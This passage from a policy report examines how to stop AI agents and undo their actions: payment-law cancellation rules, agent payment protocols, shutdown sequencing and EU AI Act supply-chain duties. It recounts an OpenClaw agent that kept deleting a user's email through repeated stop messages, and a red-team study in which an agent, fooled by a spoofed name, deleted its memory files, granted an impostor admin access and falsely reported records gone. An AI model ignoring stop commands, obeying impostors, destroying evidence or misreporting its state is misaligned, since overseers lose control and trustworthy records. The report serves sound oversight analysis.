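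By September, Services Australia had no running agent to stop, but it had still needed prompt notice because the weakness in its portal was open to anyone else who found it during the 83 days between the break-in and the email. OpenAI knew of the incident for at least the last 29 of those days. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company should have alerted the government sooner, and promised immediate incident reporting, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*. The Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

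## Stopping payments

Payment firms, unlike most outside services, work under detailed laws on when a customer can cancel a payment. Those laws help mainly before the money moves and protect consumers better than businesses. When the overseer at the recruitment firm presses stop at 10:00, nine card payments for adverts (€2,250) are awaiting collection and three instant transfers (€750) have already reached the job board. Stopping the agent does not recall any of these payments, because the remaining steps are between the job board, the banks and the card network.

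### From permission to settlement

To pay by card, the firm stores its card details with the agent program, perhaps with a spending limit. When the agent buys a €250 advert, the job board's payment processor asks the firm's bank to authorise the payment. The bank checks the card and the available money, approves the request and sets the amount aside. Later, often the same day, the processor submits the approved transaction through the card network to collect the payment. The money then usually takes another day or more to pass between the banks, which is called settlement.

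A bank transfer has no collection stage. The payer orders its own bank to send money, and the bank either does so or refuses.

| Stage | Who can still stop the payment | How |
|---|---|---|
| Permission given, nothing bought | The firm | Remove the card or lower the limit |
| Card authorisation requested | The firm's bank | Decline the request |
| Card payment authorised, not collected | The job board or its processor | Cancel the authorisation, which releases the money |
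| Card payment collected | Nobody | The job board can refund it, or the firm can dispute it |
| Instant transfer received | Nobody | The job board can send the money back |

For the nine card payments, the firm's best option at 10:00 is therefore to ask the job board to cancel the authorisations. If the board cancels all nine, the firm pays nothing. An authorisation also lapses if the board doesn't collect in time, but the firm can hardly rely on that. Blocking the card would make the agent's next purchase fail, but it would not normally affect the nine earlier ones, because the bank has already approved them and the card network expects the bank to pay.

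### Cancelling a payment under EU law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), known as the Second Payment Services Directive or PSD2, sets most of the rules. Under the first of them, which Better Regulation's *Article 64 Consent and withdrawal of consent* reproduces, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. "Authorised" here refers to the payer's consent, not to the bank's approval of a card payment. The payer can withdraw consent until the payment becomes irrevocable. Article 80 puts that moment very early for most payments an agent makes:

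| Type of payment | When the payer loses the right to cancel |
|---|---|
| Transfer, ordinary or instant | When the payer's bank receives the order |
| Transfer through a payment initiation service | When the payer consents to the service placing the order |
| Card payment | When the payer gives the seller consent to the payment |
| Direct debit | At the end of the business day before the agreed debit date |
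| Transfer scheduled for a later day | At the end of the business day before that day |

A payment initiation service provider (PISP) is a licensed company that places transfer orders from a customer's account at another bank. An AI agent may well pay through one. Banks have found the rule on these providers hard to apply. In *Irrevocability of a payment order initiated by a PISP*, a bank asked the European Banking Authority about an official opinion that refers to "cancelling an initiated transaction".

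After the deadline, the payer can cancel only if the bank agrees. For a card payment or a direct debit, the seller must agree too. The deadline for the nine card payments passed when the agent placed the orders, so at 10:00 the firm has no legal right to cancel them, even though no money has left its account.

The firm is in a better position with repeated payments, because it can withdraw its consent to the series, and any later payment then counts as unauthorised. If the job board charged the firm's card for each post that the hourly task published, the firm could withdraw its consent to those charges before anyone had found and deleted the task.

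PSD2 also lets a bank reserve the right in its contract to block a card or other payment instrument for security reasons or if it suspects fraud. If the customer reports a loss, theft or unauthorised use, the bank must prevent all further use, and it must keep a reporting channel open at all times. The duty to prevent further use applies less clearly if the customer willingly gave the card to an agent that then overspent. In practice this seldom matters, since most banks voluntarily let customers freeze a card in an app for any reason.

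Banks in the EU must also normally check a payer's identity with two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, before an electronic payment. If a person at the firm had to do this for every €250 advert, the agent could not have bought twelve adverts unnoticed. But there are exemptions, including one for secure payment systems that only businesses use, and payments a seller triggers under an earlier agreement need no new check. A firm that gives an agent a card to save time will probably pay in one of these ways.

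Businesses have fewer guaranteed rights than consumers. Article 61 lets a bank and a business customer agree that several of the rules will not apply, including those on withdrawing consent, proving authorisation and irrevocability. Member states may treat very small firms as consumers. The overseer at the recruitment firm therefore needs to know in advance what the firm's contract with its bank says. EU sales law also gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, so they can often recover the money that way, but the recruitment firm has no such right because it is a business buyer.

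### The ten-second rule

Regulation (EU) 2024/886 requires banks to deliver an instant euro transfer within ten seconds of receiving the order, at any hour on any day. Banks in the euro area have had to offer customers this service since October 2025. The payer cannot revoke an instant transfer once the bank has received the order, even within those ten seconds.

More usefully, the same regulation requires banks to let customers set a maximum for instant transfers, either per day or per payment, and change it at any time before placing an order. If the recruitment firm had set a daily maximum of €250, the bank would have refused the second and third transfers, and the firm would have saved €500. The bank enforces the limit, so neither the agent program nor the model can get round it. However, the firm has to set the limit before the agent starts spending.

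Banks must also check whether the recipient's name matches the account number before sending a transfer. This check would have found nothing wrong with the three transfers, because the money went to the job board as the agent intended.

By 10:00 the firm's remaining options differ in their legal force:

| What the firm can try | What it rests on | Effect on the nine card payments | Effect on the three transfers |
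|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the job board to cancel or refund | The board's terms, or goodwill | Can release or return all €2,250 | Can return all €750 |
| Dispute the payments through the bank | Card network rules | Possible only after collection and on listed grounds | None |
| Ask the bank to recall the money | Transfer scheme rules | None | The bank passes on a request, and the job board normally has to agree |
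| Block the card | Law after a report of unauthorised use, otherwise a bank feature | None | None |

A card dispute, or chargeback, would probably fail here. Card networks accept disputes over fraud, undelivered goods and errors such as charging twice for one order, often for up to 120 days. But the agent placed twelve separate orders and the job board supplied twelve adverts. The category for duplicate charges does not cover a buyer who ordered the same thing repeatedly.

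### The new Payment Services Regulation

The EU is replacing these rules with a Payment Services Regulation and a third directive. Parliament and the Council reached a deal in November 2025, and the Council circulated the final compromise text on 17 April 2026 as *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Member states' ambassadors approved the deal five days later, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). On 5 May, Parliament's economic committee backed the regulation by 50 votes to 2, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). Both institutions still had to formally adopt the legislation before it could be published.

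According to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, most of the regulation is expected to apply 21 months after it enters into force. Even if it had entered into force in June 2026, it would not have applied before March 2028. PSD2 will therefore still govern payments when the AI Act's stop duty for recruitment agents begins in December 2027. One of the Commission's main aims for the regulation was to help customers who pay a fraudster posing as their bank. That would not help the recruitment firm, because its agent paid a genuine seller for adverts the firm did not want.

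### Cancelling a payment under US law

American law gives consumers a right to stop repeated electronic payments from their bank accounts, including debit card payments. Under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a consumer can stop a preauthorised transfer by telling the bank at least three business days before the scheduled date. The consumer can give notice orally, but if the bank requires written confirmation, the oral notice lapses unless the consumer confirms it in writing within 14 days.

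A preauthorised transfer is one the consumer has approved in advance to recur at substantially regular intervals. If a shopping agent has signed its user up for a monthly delivery, the user can stop next month's payment, but has no equivalent right over a single purchase the agent made five minutes ago. Regulation E does not protect business accounts, so an American recruitment firm could not use it.

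Transfers from business accounts mostly come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that all the states have adopted. It does not cover card payments. Under section 4A-211, a customer can cancel a payment order if its notice gives the bank a reasonable opportunity to act before the bank accepts the order. A bank normally accepts an order by carrying it out. If the customer and the bank have agreed on a security procedure, the cancellation must pass it unless the bank waives this. An overseer who phones the bank without the right codes may therefore fail to cancel the order.

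After a bank accepts a payment order, the sender can cancel it only if the bank agrees or the rules of the transfer system allow it. Once the recipient's bank has accepted the order, section 4A-211 also requires that the payment was unauthorised or that the sender made one of three mistakes: sending a duplicate, paying someone not entitled to the money, or paying more than the recipient was owed.

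The duplicate ground would cover an agent program that restarted after a crash and paid twice for one advert. It would not clearly cover twelve orders for twelve adverts, since the job board is entitled to €250 for each. Even for a true duplicate, the recipient's bank must agree to the cancellation or a system rule must permit it. The bank can then recover the money from the recipient only as far as the law on mistaken payments allows.

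Slower transfers leave more room for correction. The rules of the ACH network, which carries most American payroll and bill payments, let a sender reverse a duplicate payment or one for the wrong amount within five banking days of settlement. The rules allow reversals only for specific errors, which do not include regretting a purchase. Payments on the two American instant networks, FedNow and RTP, become final within seconds.

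### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose the recruitment firm had told its agent to buy three adverts and the agent bought twelve. The firm seems not to have authorised the other nine. Whether those payments were authorised matters because under PSD2 a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A consumer has up to 13 months to report one, although a business may have agreed to a shorter period.

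PSD2 does not mention AI agents. The firm can argue that Article 64 requires the payer's consent, and that it never consented to a fourth advert. Article 72 partly supports this argument, since a record of the card's use does not necessarily prove that the payer authorised the payment. The bank can answer that the firm gave the agent valid credentials and that every order arrived in the agreed form.

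For ordinary overspending, the bank has the better case. It could not have known about an instruction that the firm gave only to its agent, and national rules on agency often bind a business to what its representative appears entitled to do. The firm's case would be much stronger if it had registered the limit with the bank or withdrawn its consent before the payment. It would also be stronger if the agent had found and used a card that nobody had given it. The EU's Court of Justice has not settled the question.

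American consumer law addresses a similar situation more directly. Under the official interpretation of Regulation E, a consumer who gives someone access to an account is fully liable if that person spends more than the consumer allowed. The liability ends when the consumer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised. Software is not a "person" under the regulation, so a bank might treat an agent as the consumer's own tool, or treat the company that runs it as the person with access. Either way, the consumer will probably have to pay for the overspending. Telling the bank is worthwhile even when it is too late to recall the last payment, because it improves the consumer's claim over any later one.

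For credit cards, a different federal law caps the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but use counts as authorised if the user had actual, implied or apparent authority. An agent with the cardholder's permission to shop will usually have at least apparent authority. The cardholder can still dispute certain billing errors within 60 days of the statement, including charges for goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed. *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report by the payments news site PYMNTS on a November banking conference, notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase.

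A firm that pays by bank transfer has the weakest claim. Under section 4A-202, a payment order binds the firm if the firm authorised it or is responsible for it under agency law. Even an unauthorised order can bind the firm if the bank acted in good faith and correctly followed a commercially reasonable security procedure. An agent with the firm's real credentials will normally pass that procedure. Section 4A-203 makes an exception for orders from outsiders, but not for orders from someone the firm had entrusted with making payments.

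The agent cannot pay anybody back. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out that existing US law cannot hold an agent legally responsible. The loss therefore falls on the user unless they can shift it to the vendor, the seller or the bank. At the November conference, an enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions. A practical argument for this is that a bank may see only what the agent spent, as PYMNTS notes, while the provider may have a record of what the user asked for and can change the software. Providers would reasonably object to paying when the instruction was unclear. The attorney was describing who ought to bear the loss, so a recruitment firm that wants this protection now has to negotiate it in its contract with the vendor.

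### Spending limits built for agents

Visa, Mastercard and Google have each designed ways to tell a payment system what an agent may buy, so that the system can check limits that would otherwise exist only in the user's instructions to the agent. None of these schemes creates a legal right to recall a payment.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards. The user signs a digital permission called a mandate. If the user is present, the mandate covers one particular purchase. If the agent will shop alone, the user signs an "open" mandate that contains conditions. When the agent finds something to buy, it uses its own key to sign a "closed" mandate for that purchase. The seller checks the purchase against the user's conditions, and the user's payment provider checks the payment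 against them.

According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the payment conditions can include:

- a maximum amount for each payment
- a total budget
- a list of permitted recipients
- how often the agent may pay, and how many times
- the dates between which a payment may take place

Ordinary software must check the conditions, and a check fails if the software does not recognise one of them. The protocol's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent an attacker from manipulating an agent with hidden instructions, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. The conditions cannot stop an agent from choosing badly, but they limit how much a bad choice can cost. If the recruitment firm had signed a mandate with a €1,000 budget and the agent had attempted all twelve purchases under it, the system would have allowed four adverts and refused the other eight, worth €2,000.

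The protocol's provisions for ending a mandate early are less developed. AP2's technical specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol*, recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task, and the sample mandates in the documentation last one hour. The documentation also says that the agent's software "should" let users manage active mandates, which in a technical standard is a recommendation, not a requirement. It appears to define no message for telling sellers and payment providers that a user has revoked a mandate. If the firm shut down the agent program, a second copy with the same key could keep using an unexpired mandate until it had spent the budget. To stop this, the firm would have to ask its payment provider to refuse further requests.

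Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification, is similar but allows longer permissions. It separates the user's permission from the agent's signature on each purchase. The signature expires after about five minutes, but the permission for an agent acting alone lasts between 24 hours and 30 days, and the agent can keep signing new purchases throughout that time. The payment system can enforce conditions on the amount, the recipient and the seller, but product descriptions such as colour and size are only for information, so an agent could buy the wrong product without breaking any enforceable condition.

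The Mastercard draft leaves key management and dispute resolution to others. A firm that wanted to end a 30-day permission on its second day would probably have to ask the card issuer to cancel the agent's payment token, a substitute card number that only the agent uses. Mastercard announced such tokens for its Agent Pay programme in April 2025. One of Mastercard's examples is a small textile company whose agent pays a foreign supplier with a virtual corporate card, so Mastercard has at least considered business users like the recruitment firm.

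Visa has the clearest cancellation function of the three. In its Intelligent Commerce service, the user approves a purchase instruction, and the agent's provider must register with Visa before the agent can obtain payment credentials. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce* page lists spending limits and the management of mandates among the service's functions. In PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, a Visa executive said that the network stores the instruction and forwards a purchase to the card-issuing bank only "if everything matches".

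Visa's developer guide includes a command for cancelling an instruction. The request must identify the person, state how and when the service verified them, and describe the device. This prevents a stranger from cancelling someone else's purchases, but it could slow down an overseer if a colleague had approved the original instruction. In Bank of America's guide to the same service, the agent sends the cancellation when a customer decides not to buy. The firm should therefore cancel its instructions before it shuts down the agent program, as with emails queued at an outside service. Cancelling an instruction does not reverse a payment that the bank has already authorised.

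Visa also issues agent-specific tokens and provides tools to manage them after issue. Cancelling an agent's token stops its payments but leaves the firm's ordinary card working, so the overseer has less reason to hesitate. The firm has any of these controls only if its vendor, its bank and the job board have all adopted the same scheme.

### Stablecoin payments

A stablecoin is a digital token that a company issues and promises to redeem for a currency such as the dollar. It is issued on a blockchain, which is a shared record of transactions. Agents can pay with stablecoins without a card or a bank account. AP2's designers also intend the protocol to work with stablecoins, through a payment standard called x402.

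A payer cannot reverse a stablecoin payment once it is confirmed on the blockchain, and there is no bank to pass on a dispute. The payer may have a brief chance to cancel before then. In the usual x402 method for USDC, a widely used dollar stablecoin, the payer signs a time-limited permission, which the seller's side submits to the blockchain. The payer can cancel the permission until it is submitted, but an automated seller will often submit it within seconds.

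Circle and Tether, which issue the two largest dollar stablecoins, can block a blockchain address so that the tokens in it can no longer move. The payer cannot do this. Blocking the address stops the recipient from spending the tokens but does not return them to the payer, and it fails if the recipient has already moved the tokens or exchanged them for something else. The EU's law on crypto-assets gives whoever holds a stablecoin the right to redeem it at face value, but the payer cannot use this right after an unwanted payment because the recipient now holds the stablecoin.

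In the United States, the GENIUS Act of 2025 turns this ability into a legal duty. Stablecoin issuers must have the technical means to obey a lawful order to seize, freeze or destroy tokens, or to prevent their transfer. The Act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. It is one of the few laws that require an outside service to be able to stop transactions it did not start, and it applies whether a person or an agent made the payment. But the duty is to obey public authorities, so a payer cannot use it to stop a payment. A court might order a freeze if an agent had sent $2 million to a thief. It would be very unlikely to order one if an agent had bought too many adverts from an honest job board, and the tokens would probably have moved before it ruled.

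### What regulators have said

Financial regulators have raised questions about agent payments that they have not yet answered. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on how financial institutions should manage the risks of their own use of AI, including AI agents. The guidelines address institutions' risk management, so they would not give customers a new right to cancel an agent's payment.

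Britain has gone further towards specific rules. The Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Delegated authority matters most for stopping payments, because a bank can more easily refuse an agent's order if it knows what the customer permitted and when that permission ended.

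British banks must refund many customers who are tricked into sending money to a criminal. That rule was written for people who are deceived, so it fits badly when a fraudster tricks an AI agent into making a payment the customer never saw. In *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (RUSI, December 2026), Arzu Abbasova asks who should bear the loss in such cases and argues that regulation has not caught up.

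US lawmakers discussed AI agents alongside stablecoins on 2 September 2026. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) describes the basic problem as knowing who sent an agent and who takes responsibility when it moves money.

Banks have begun to address liability for AI agents' actions in their customer terms. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were examining banks' liability policies for AI agents, including whether they were unfair. A term that made customers liable for everything an agent did could matter most to firms like the recruitment company, because payment law on both sides of the Atlantic leaves much of a business customer's protection to its contract.

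## What is left after a stop

Payment law sets a moment after which the payer can no longer cancel. For the rest of an agent's work, the EU AI Act requires only a halt "in a safe state", a phrase it does not define. Perez found no definition in any other instrument he surveyed. He argues that whether a halted agent is in a safe state depends on which stop site someone used and what they preserved at each step.

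A machine is in a safe state, roughly, when nobody gets hurt if everything stays as it is. That can be different from being switched off. For example, a crane that lifts scrap steel with an electromagnet drops its load when the power fails.

A system can still be dangerous after it has stopped, as Perez's account of the Lac-Mégantic disaster shows. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above the Quebec town. He set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Regulators responded with orders on how to secure a stopped train.

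An agent would be in a comparable safe state if no linked task was half done and nothing it had started could have a further effect without a person's decision. The recruitment firm's agent is far from that state at 10:00. Its program has halted, but 340 letters are still going out and the job board will publish another advert within the hour. Under the Act, though, "safe" probably refers to health, safety and fundamental rights, the interests that human oversight protects. A court could therefore find the state safe even if unwanted adverts kept appearing, but it could find it unsafe if the queued letters rejected people because of their age.

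### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. The last column gives a rough equivalent for an agent.

| Category | What happens to the machine | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power at once | Someone kills the program and revokes its credentials immediately |
| 1 | It uses its power to come to a controlled stop, then loses power | The program takes no new work, sends cancellations, then loses its credentials |
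| 2 | It comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power | The agent pauses, with the program running and the credentials valid |

The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, because a machine that still has power can start moving again. A pause button on an agent belongs in category 2. It is useful while someone checks a suspicious result, but a vendor should not present it as the emergency stop.

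EU machinery law requires machines designed to work together to have stop controls that can also stop related equipment that could be dangerous if left running. The AI Act has no such rule for an agent and the email service it uses. The difference is understandable, because nobody designed those two products as one installation.

Stopping everything at once can be worse than letting an agent finish a task whose steps depend on each other. Suppose the recruitment agent is moving a candidate's interview from Tuesday to Thursday. It cancels the Tuesday booking, the calendar service notifies the candidate, and a second later the overseer kills the program. The candidate now has no interview and no explanation, but the agent would have booked Thursday if it had run for two more seconds. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX with immediate effect in March 2019,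 it still let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

A controlled stop takes time, however, and it relies on a program that may itself be at fault. If an agent is breaking into another company's servers, nobody should let it finish. For a task like the interview, the vendor can reduce the risk by having ordinary code, instead of the model, complete or reverse the step from a fixed list. The code would have perhaps ten seconds before it lost its credentials, whether or not it had finished. The vendor could also have the agent book Thursday before it cancels Tuesday, so that a stop leaves, at worst, two bookings.

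### Getting a stop command through

None of this can start until the stop command reaches something that will carry it out. When Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent was deleting her email in February 2026, her messages reached only the model. The screenshot that Willison describes shows that she asked at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept issuing commands. She had the authority to stop it, since both the agent and the inbox were hers.

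OpenClaw (2026) then added more phrases that abort a run, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", in test release 2026.2.24. These phrases match two of Yue's messages, but the release notes do not mention her, so this may be a coincidence.

The new list of stop phrases helps only when the user's entire message is one of those phrases, and "stop deleting my emails" is not among those in OpenClaw's *FAQ*. By default, the program adds any other message to the current run as guidance for the model's next step. To stop processes that the agent has started in the background, the user has to ask the agent to run a separate command. A stop button outside the chat, connected to the program, would avoid most of these difficulties.

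An agent can also obey a stop command from the wrong person. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to break OpenClaw agents that had their own email accounts, files and access to Discord, a chat service. One researcher changed their display name to Chris, the name of the owner of an agent called Ash. In the channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking, Ash checked the researcher's account number, which had not changed, and refused to cooperate.

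The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier exchange and accepted the name as proof of identity. It deleted the files that held its memory, its tool settings and its records of dealings with people, and gave the impostor administrative access. According to the study's case summary, Ash also complied with a system shutdown, and Perez repeats this, but the screenshot's caption states only that it began preparing one. The deletion is more worrying because it meant that a false stop command also destroyed evidence.

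Perez concludes that a control outside the agent should check who is giving the command and whether that person may give it. The agent should not be able to decide whether a valid command binds it, or to disable the mechanism that enforces the command. For Ash, Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent account number into the agent's instructions. They acknowledge that this works only on Discord. It would also leave the checking to the model rather than to the outside control Perez recommends.

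Strict checks can delay a genuine stop. Perez gives the example of Washington's transit authority, which once kept quiet about the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and injure riders. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled him or her. The fear of misuse was reasonable, since one British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018.

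A sensible compromise for agents is to match the identity check to the damage a false command could do. Any employee on duty at the recruitment firm could be allowed to pause the email queue, while deleting the queue, erasing files or restarting the agent should require a verified identity. This would work less well for a hospital agent that orders drugs, because even a short pause might hurt someone.

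### An orderly stop at the recruitment firm

Perez compares stopping an agent to shutting down a chemical plant. Operators shut a plant down in a set order because an abrupt halt can release heat and pressure that the running process contained. To stop an agent cleanly, an operator likewise has to close each scheduled task and each instruction already sent.

At 10:00 the firm first has to prevent new actions. The agent program should refuse every tool request from the model and keep only a short list of cancellation commands. Someone also has to switch off anything that might restart the agent. By default, OpenClaw prompts an agent every 30 minutes to check for work, and it can also run scheduled jobs. If the recruitment agent worked the same way and the stop ended only its current run, it could be active again by 10:30.

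The firm should deal with the pending actions next, starting with the fastest. If the email service sends one letter a second, all 340 letters will go out in under six minutes, while the hourly posting task may not run for up to an hour, so the firm should pause the email queue before dealing with the job board. Pausing the queue is better than deleting it because some of the rejections may be correct and the letters are evidence of how the agent sorted the candidates. The overseer can then copy the hourly task's settings and delete the task. Some letters will go out before the pause takes effect, so the firm needs a final count from the email service. If that count is 85 instead of 60, the firm has 85 people to write to and 315 letters on hold.

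A letter that has already been delivered needs what software engineers call a compensating transaction, a second action that makes up for the first. The idea comes from database design. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long job into steps and pairing each step with another that undoes it, so that a system that fails halfway can undo the completed steps in reverse order. They recognised that this may not restore the earlier state. For example, cancelling a booking frees the room, but somebody else may already have been turned away.

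The firm may be unable to fully remedy the 60 rejections, because a candidate may have accepted another job before it writes again. A hasty correction can also do new harm. If 45 of the 60 rejections were right, telling everyone to ignore the last letter would give 45 people false hope. The firm would do better to tell all 60 that a person is reviewing the decision, and then write to each with the result. An employee should send these messages, since the agent's judgement is in question. For the posting task, the equivalent is to take down the unwanted adverts and tell anyone who applied through them.

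Undoing an agent's actions is much easier if somebody has prepared for it. One command in Yue's screenshot mentions moving old messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so she may have been able to recover them. Perez proposes that the law require a delay of this kind before certain harmful actions become final, unless the delay would itself be dangerous. If the firm had held its rejection letters for an hour, it would have had far fewer than 60 to correct.

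The firm also has to tell the email service and the job board that it has stopped the agent, so their staff do not mistake a paused queue for a fault and release it. It should copy the logs before anyone shuts down the server, and store them where the agent cannot reach them. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested could edit their own memory files and operating instructions, so those files would be poor evidence of what happened.

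Confirmation of a stop has to come from each outside service, because an agent's own report can be wrong. Ash assured a researcher that "the record is gone" while the conversation was still in the material the model was working from. It also announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then replied to the next person who addressed it. The recruitment firm therefore needs to see a paused queue in the email account and no scheduled task at the job board. If a service does not confirm the stop, the firm should assume that the task is still running. London's Metropolitan Railway had a similar rule in 1898. A driver who ran over a detonator, a small warning charge on the rail, had to stop and, if no further signal followed, treat its absence as a danger signal.

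Restarting needs a separate decision. Under EU machinery law, releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine, only make a restart possible. The 737 MAX returned to service after the aviation authority had specified corrective work for every aircraft, with no date fixed in advance. The recruitment firm's conditions for restarting can be simpler, but they should include correcting the agent's task record. Otherwise the agent may queue 340 letters again because they are marked as unsent. Someone other than the person under pressure to fill the vacancies should approve the restart.

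### Which steps the law requires

Existing laws cover parts of this sequence, mostly the early steps and the paperwork.

| Step | Closest existing duty | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent new actions | EU AI Act, from December 2027 for recruitment agents | Most agents that are not high-risk |
| Cancel pending actions | Vietnam's duty on deployers to help put a serious incident right | No mention of queues or stored tasks |
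| Undo completed effects | A person's right under EU data protection law to contest a decision that software alone has made | The person has to contest it |
| Tell those affected | EU AI Act notices to the provider and authorities | The outside services |
| Preserve evidence | EU AI Act duty to keep logs for at least six months | Records the deployer does not control |
| Confirm the stop | None | The whole step |
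| Set conditions for restart | None in the AI laws Perez surveyed | The whole step |

Perez found that no instrument fixes the order of these steps. The EU AI Act comes closest, but it only sets the order in which companies and authorities must be told about a problem. Article 73 of the Act also protects some evidence after a serious incident, because a provider must inform the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This would restrain a vendor that wanted to patch the recruitment agent immediately.

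Requiring the same shutdown sequence for all agents by law would probably be a mistake. The email queue came first at the recruitment firm only because it was emptying fastest, whereas an agent attacking a server should be cut off immediately. American rules for hazardous chemical plants instead require each operator to write shutdown procedures for its own process and to assign emergency shutdown to qualified staff. The vendor of a recruitment agent could write a similar procedure now, but the steps for the email service and the job board would work only as far as those companies let a customer pause, cancel and check.

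## Who must act when the deployer cannot stop everything itself

Article 25 of the EU AI Act divides responsibility among the companies that build, rebrand, modify or supply parts for a high-risk system. It can make the recruitment firm the legal provider of an agent another company built, and it obliges some suppliers to help a provider comply with the Act. It does not oblige a job board to help in an emergency, so the firm depends on its contracts for that help. People harmed by a late or failed stop depend on liability law.

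### How a deployer becomes the provider

Under the amended text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. A substantial modification is, roughly, a change that the provider did not plan for in its assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

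The firm could do any of these things without thinking of itself as a software company. It might offer the agent to its clients under its own brand. A contractor might rewrite the agent program to restart after every outage and disable the vendor's stop button in the process. Or the firm might have a general office agent rank applicants instead of buying recruitment software.

The firm would then have to provide the stop function and disable or recall a dangerous agent. The original vendor would no longer be the provider of that system, but it would still have to cooperate. Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus, cooperation can include handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the new provider access for testing. A vendor that refuses can face the same maximum fine as one that breaches Article 14.

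Perez objects that the duty to act can move to the company less able to stop the system. Suppose the firm has rebranded an agent that still runs on the vendor's servers. The firm must disable the agent if it becomes dangerous, but only the vendor can switch off the servers. Perez adds that the vendor's remaining duties concern conformity assessment, the check before sale that a system meets the Act's requirements, rather than stopping the system.

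The wording is somewhat better for the firm than he suggests. The vendor must give reasonably expected assistance with "the obligations set out in this Regulation". The main example is conformity assessment, but the obligations also include disabling a dangerous system. However, the article sets no deadline for the vendor's help, so the firm might still be arguing with the vendor about it while the agent is running. If the firm only rebrands the agent, it has a safer option: the two companies can agree that the vendor keeps the provider's duties. The article mentions no such option for a firm that modifies the agent.

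The firm that uses an office agent to rank applicants could be worse off. If the vendor has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, the vendor owes the firm no cooperation. The firm would then be the agent's provider, but nobody would be required to explain the agent to it.

Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 would limit a similar tactic. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a general-purpose system would count as high-risk from the start unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses across the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the other documents showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. If the office agent's disclaimer failed this test, its vendor would have been the provider of a high-risk system all along, and the firm would have been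 only a deployer.

The AI Office was also drafting guidelines on supply-chain responsibilities and substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). These guidelines matter especially for agents because vendors change agents often.

### Which suppliers must sign an agreement

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process "used or integrated" in the high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act.

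Perez points out that the article does not cover what these companies owe each other when someone has to stop the system. But the stop function is one of the provider's obligations, so an agreement that omitted the help needed to build it would be incomplete. A model provider could, for example, agree to use an error code that distinguishes a suspension from an outage, and to give each customer's agent its own identifier so that it can cut off one without the others. These terms help with design but do not commit the model provider to act at 10:00 on a particular morning, and the recruitment firm is not a party to the agreement.

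The article clearly covers a model that the vendor buys access to. The original Act did not list models among the things a third party supplies, but the Digital Omnibus added them. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties in AI Act changes* described the plan as extending cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and making breaches punishable.

The article exempts tools and components released under a free and open-source licence, but not general-purpose models. A laboratory that publishes a model for anyone to download would therefore seem to need an agreement with every vendor that builds a high-risk agent on it, including vendors it doesn't know about. A detailed licence might satisfy the requirement, but it would not help anyone stop an agent, because the laboratory has no control over the downloaded copies.

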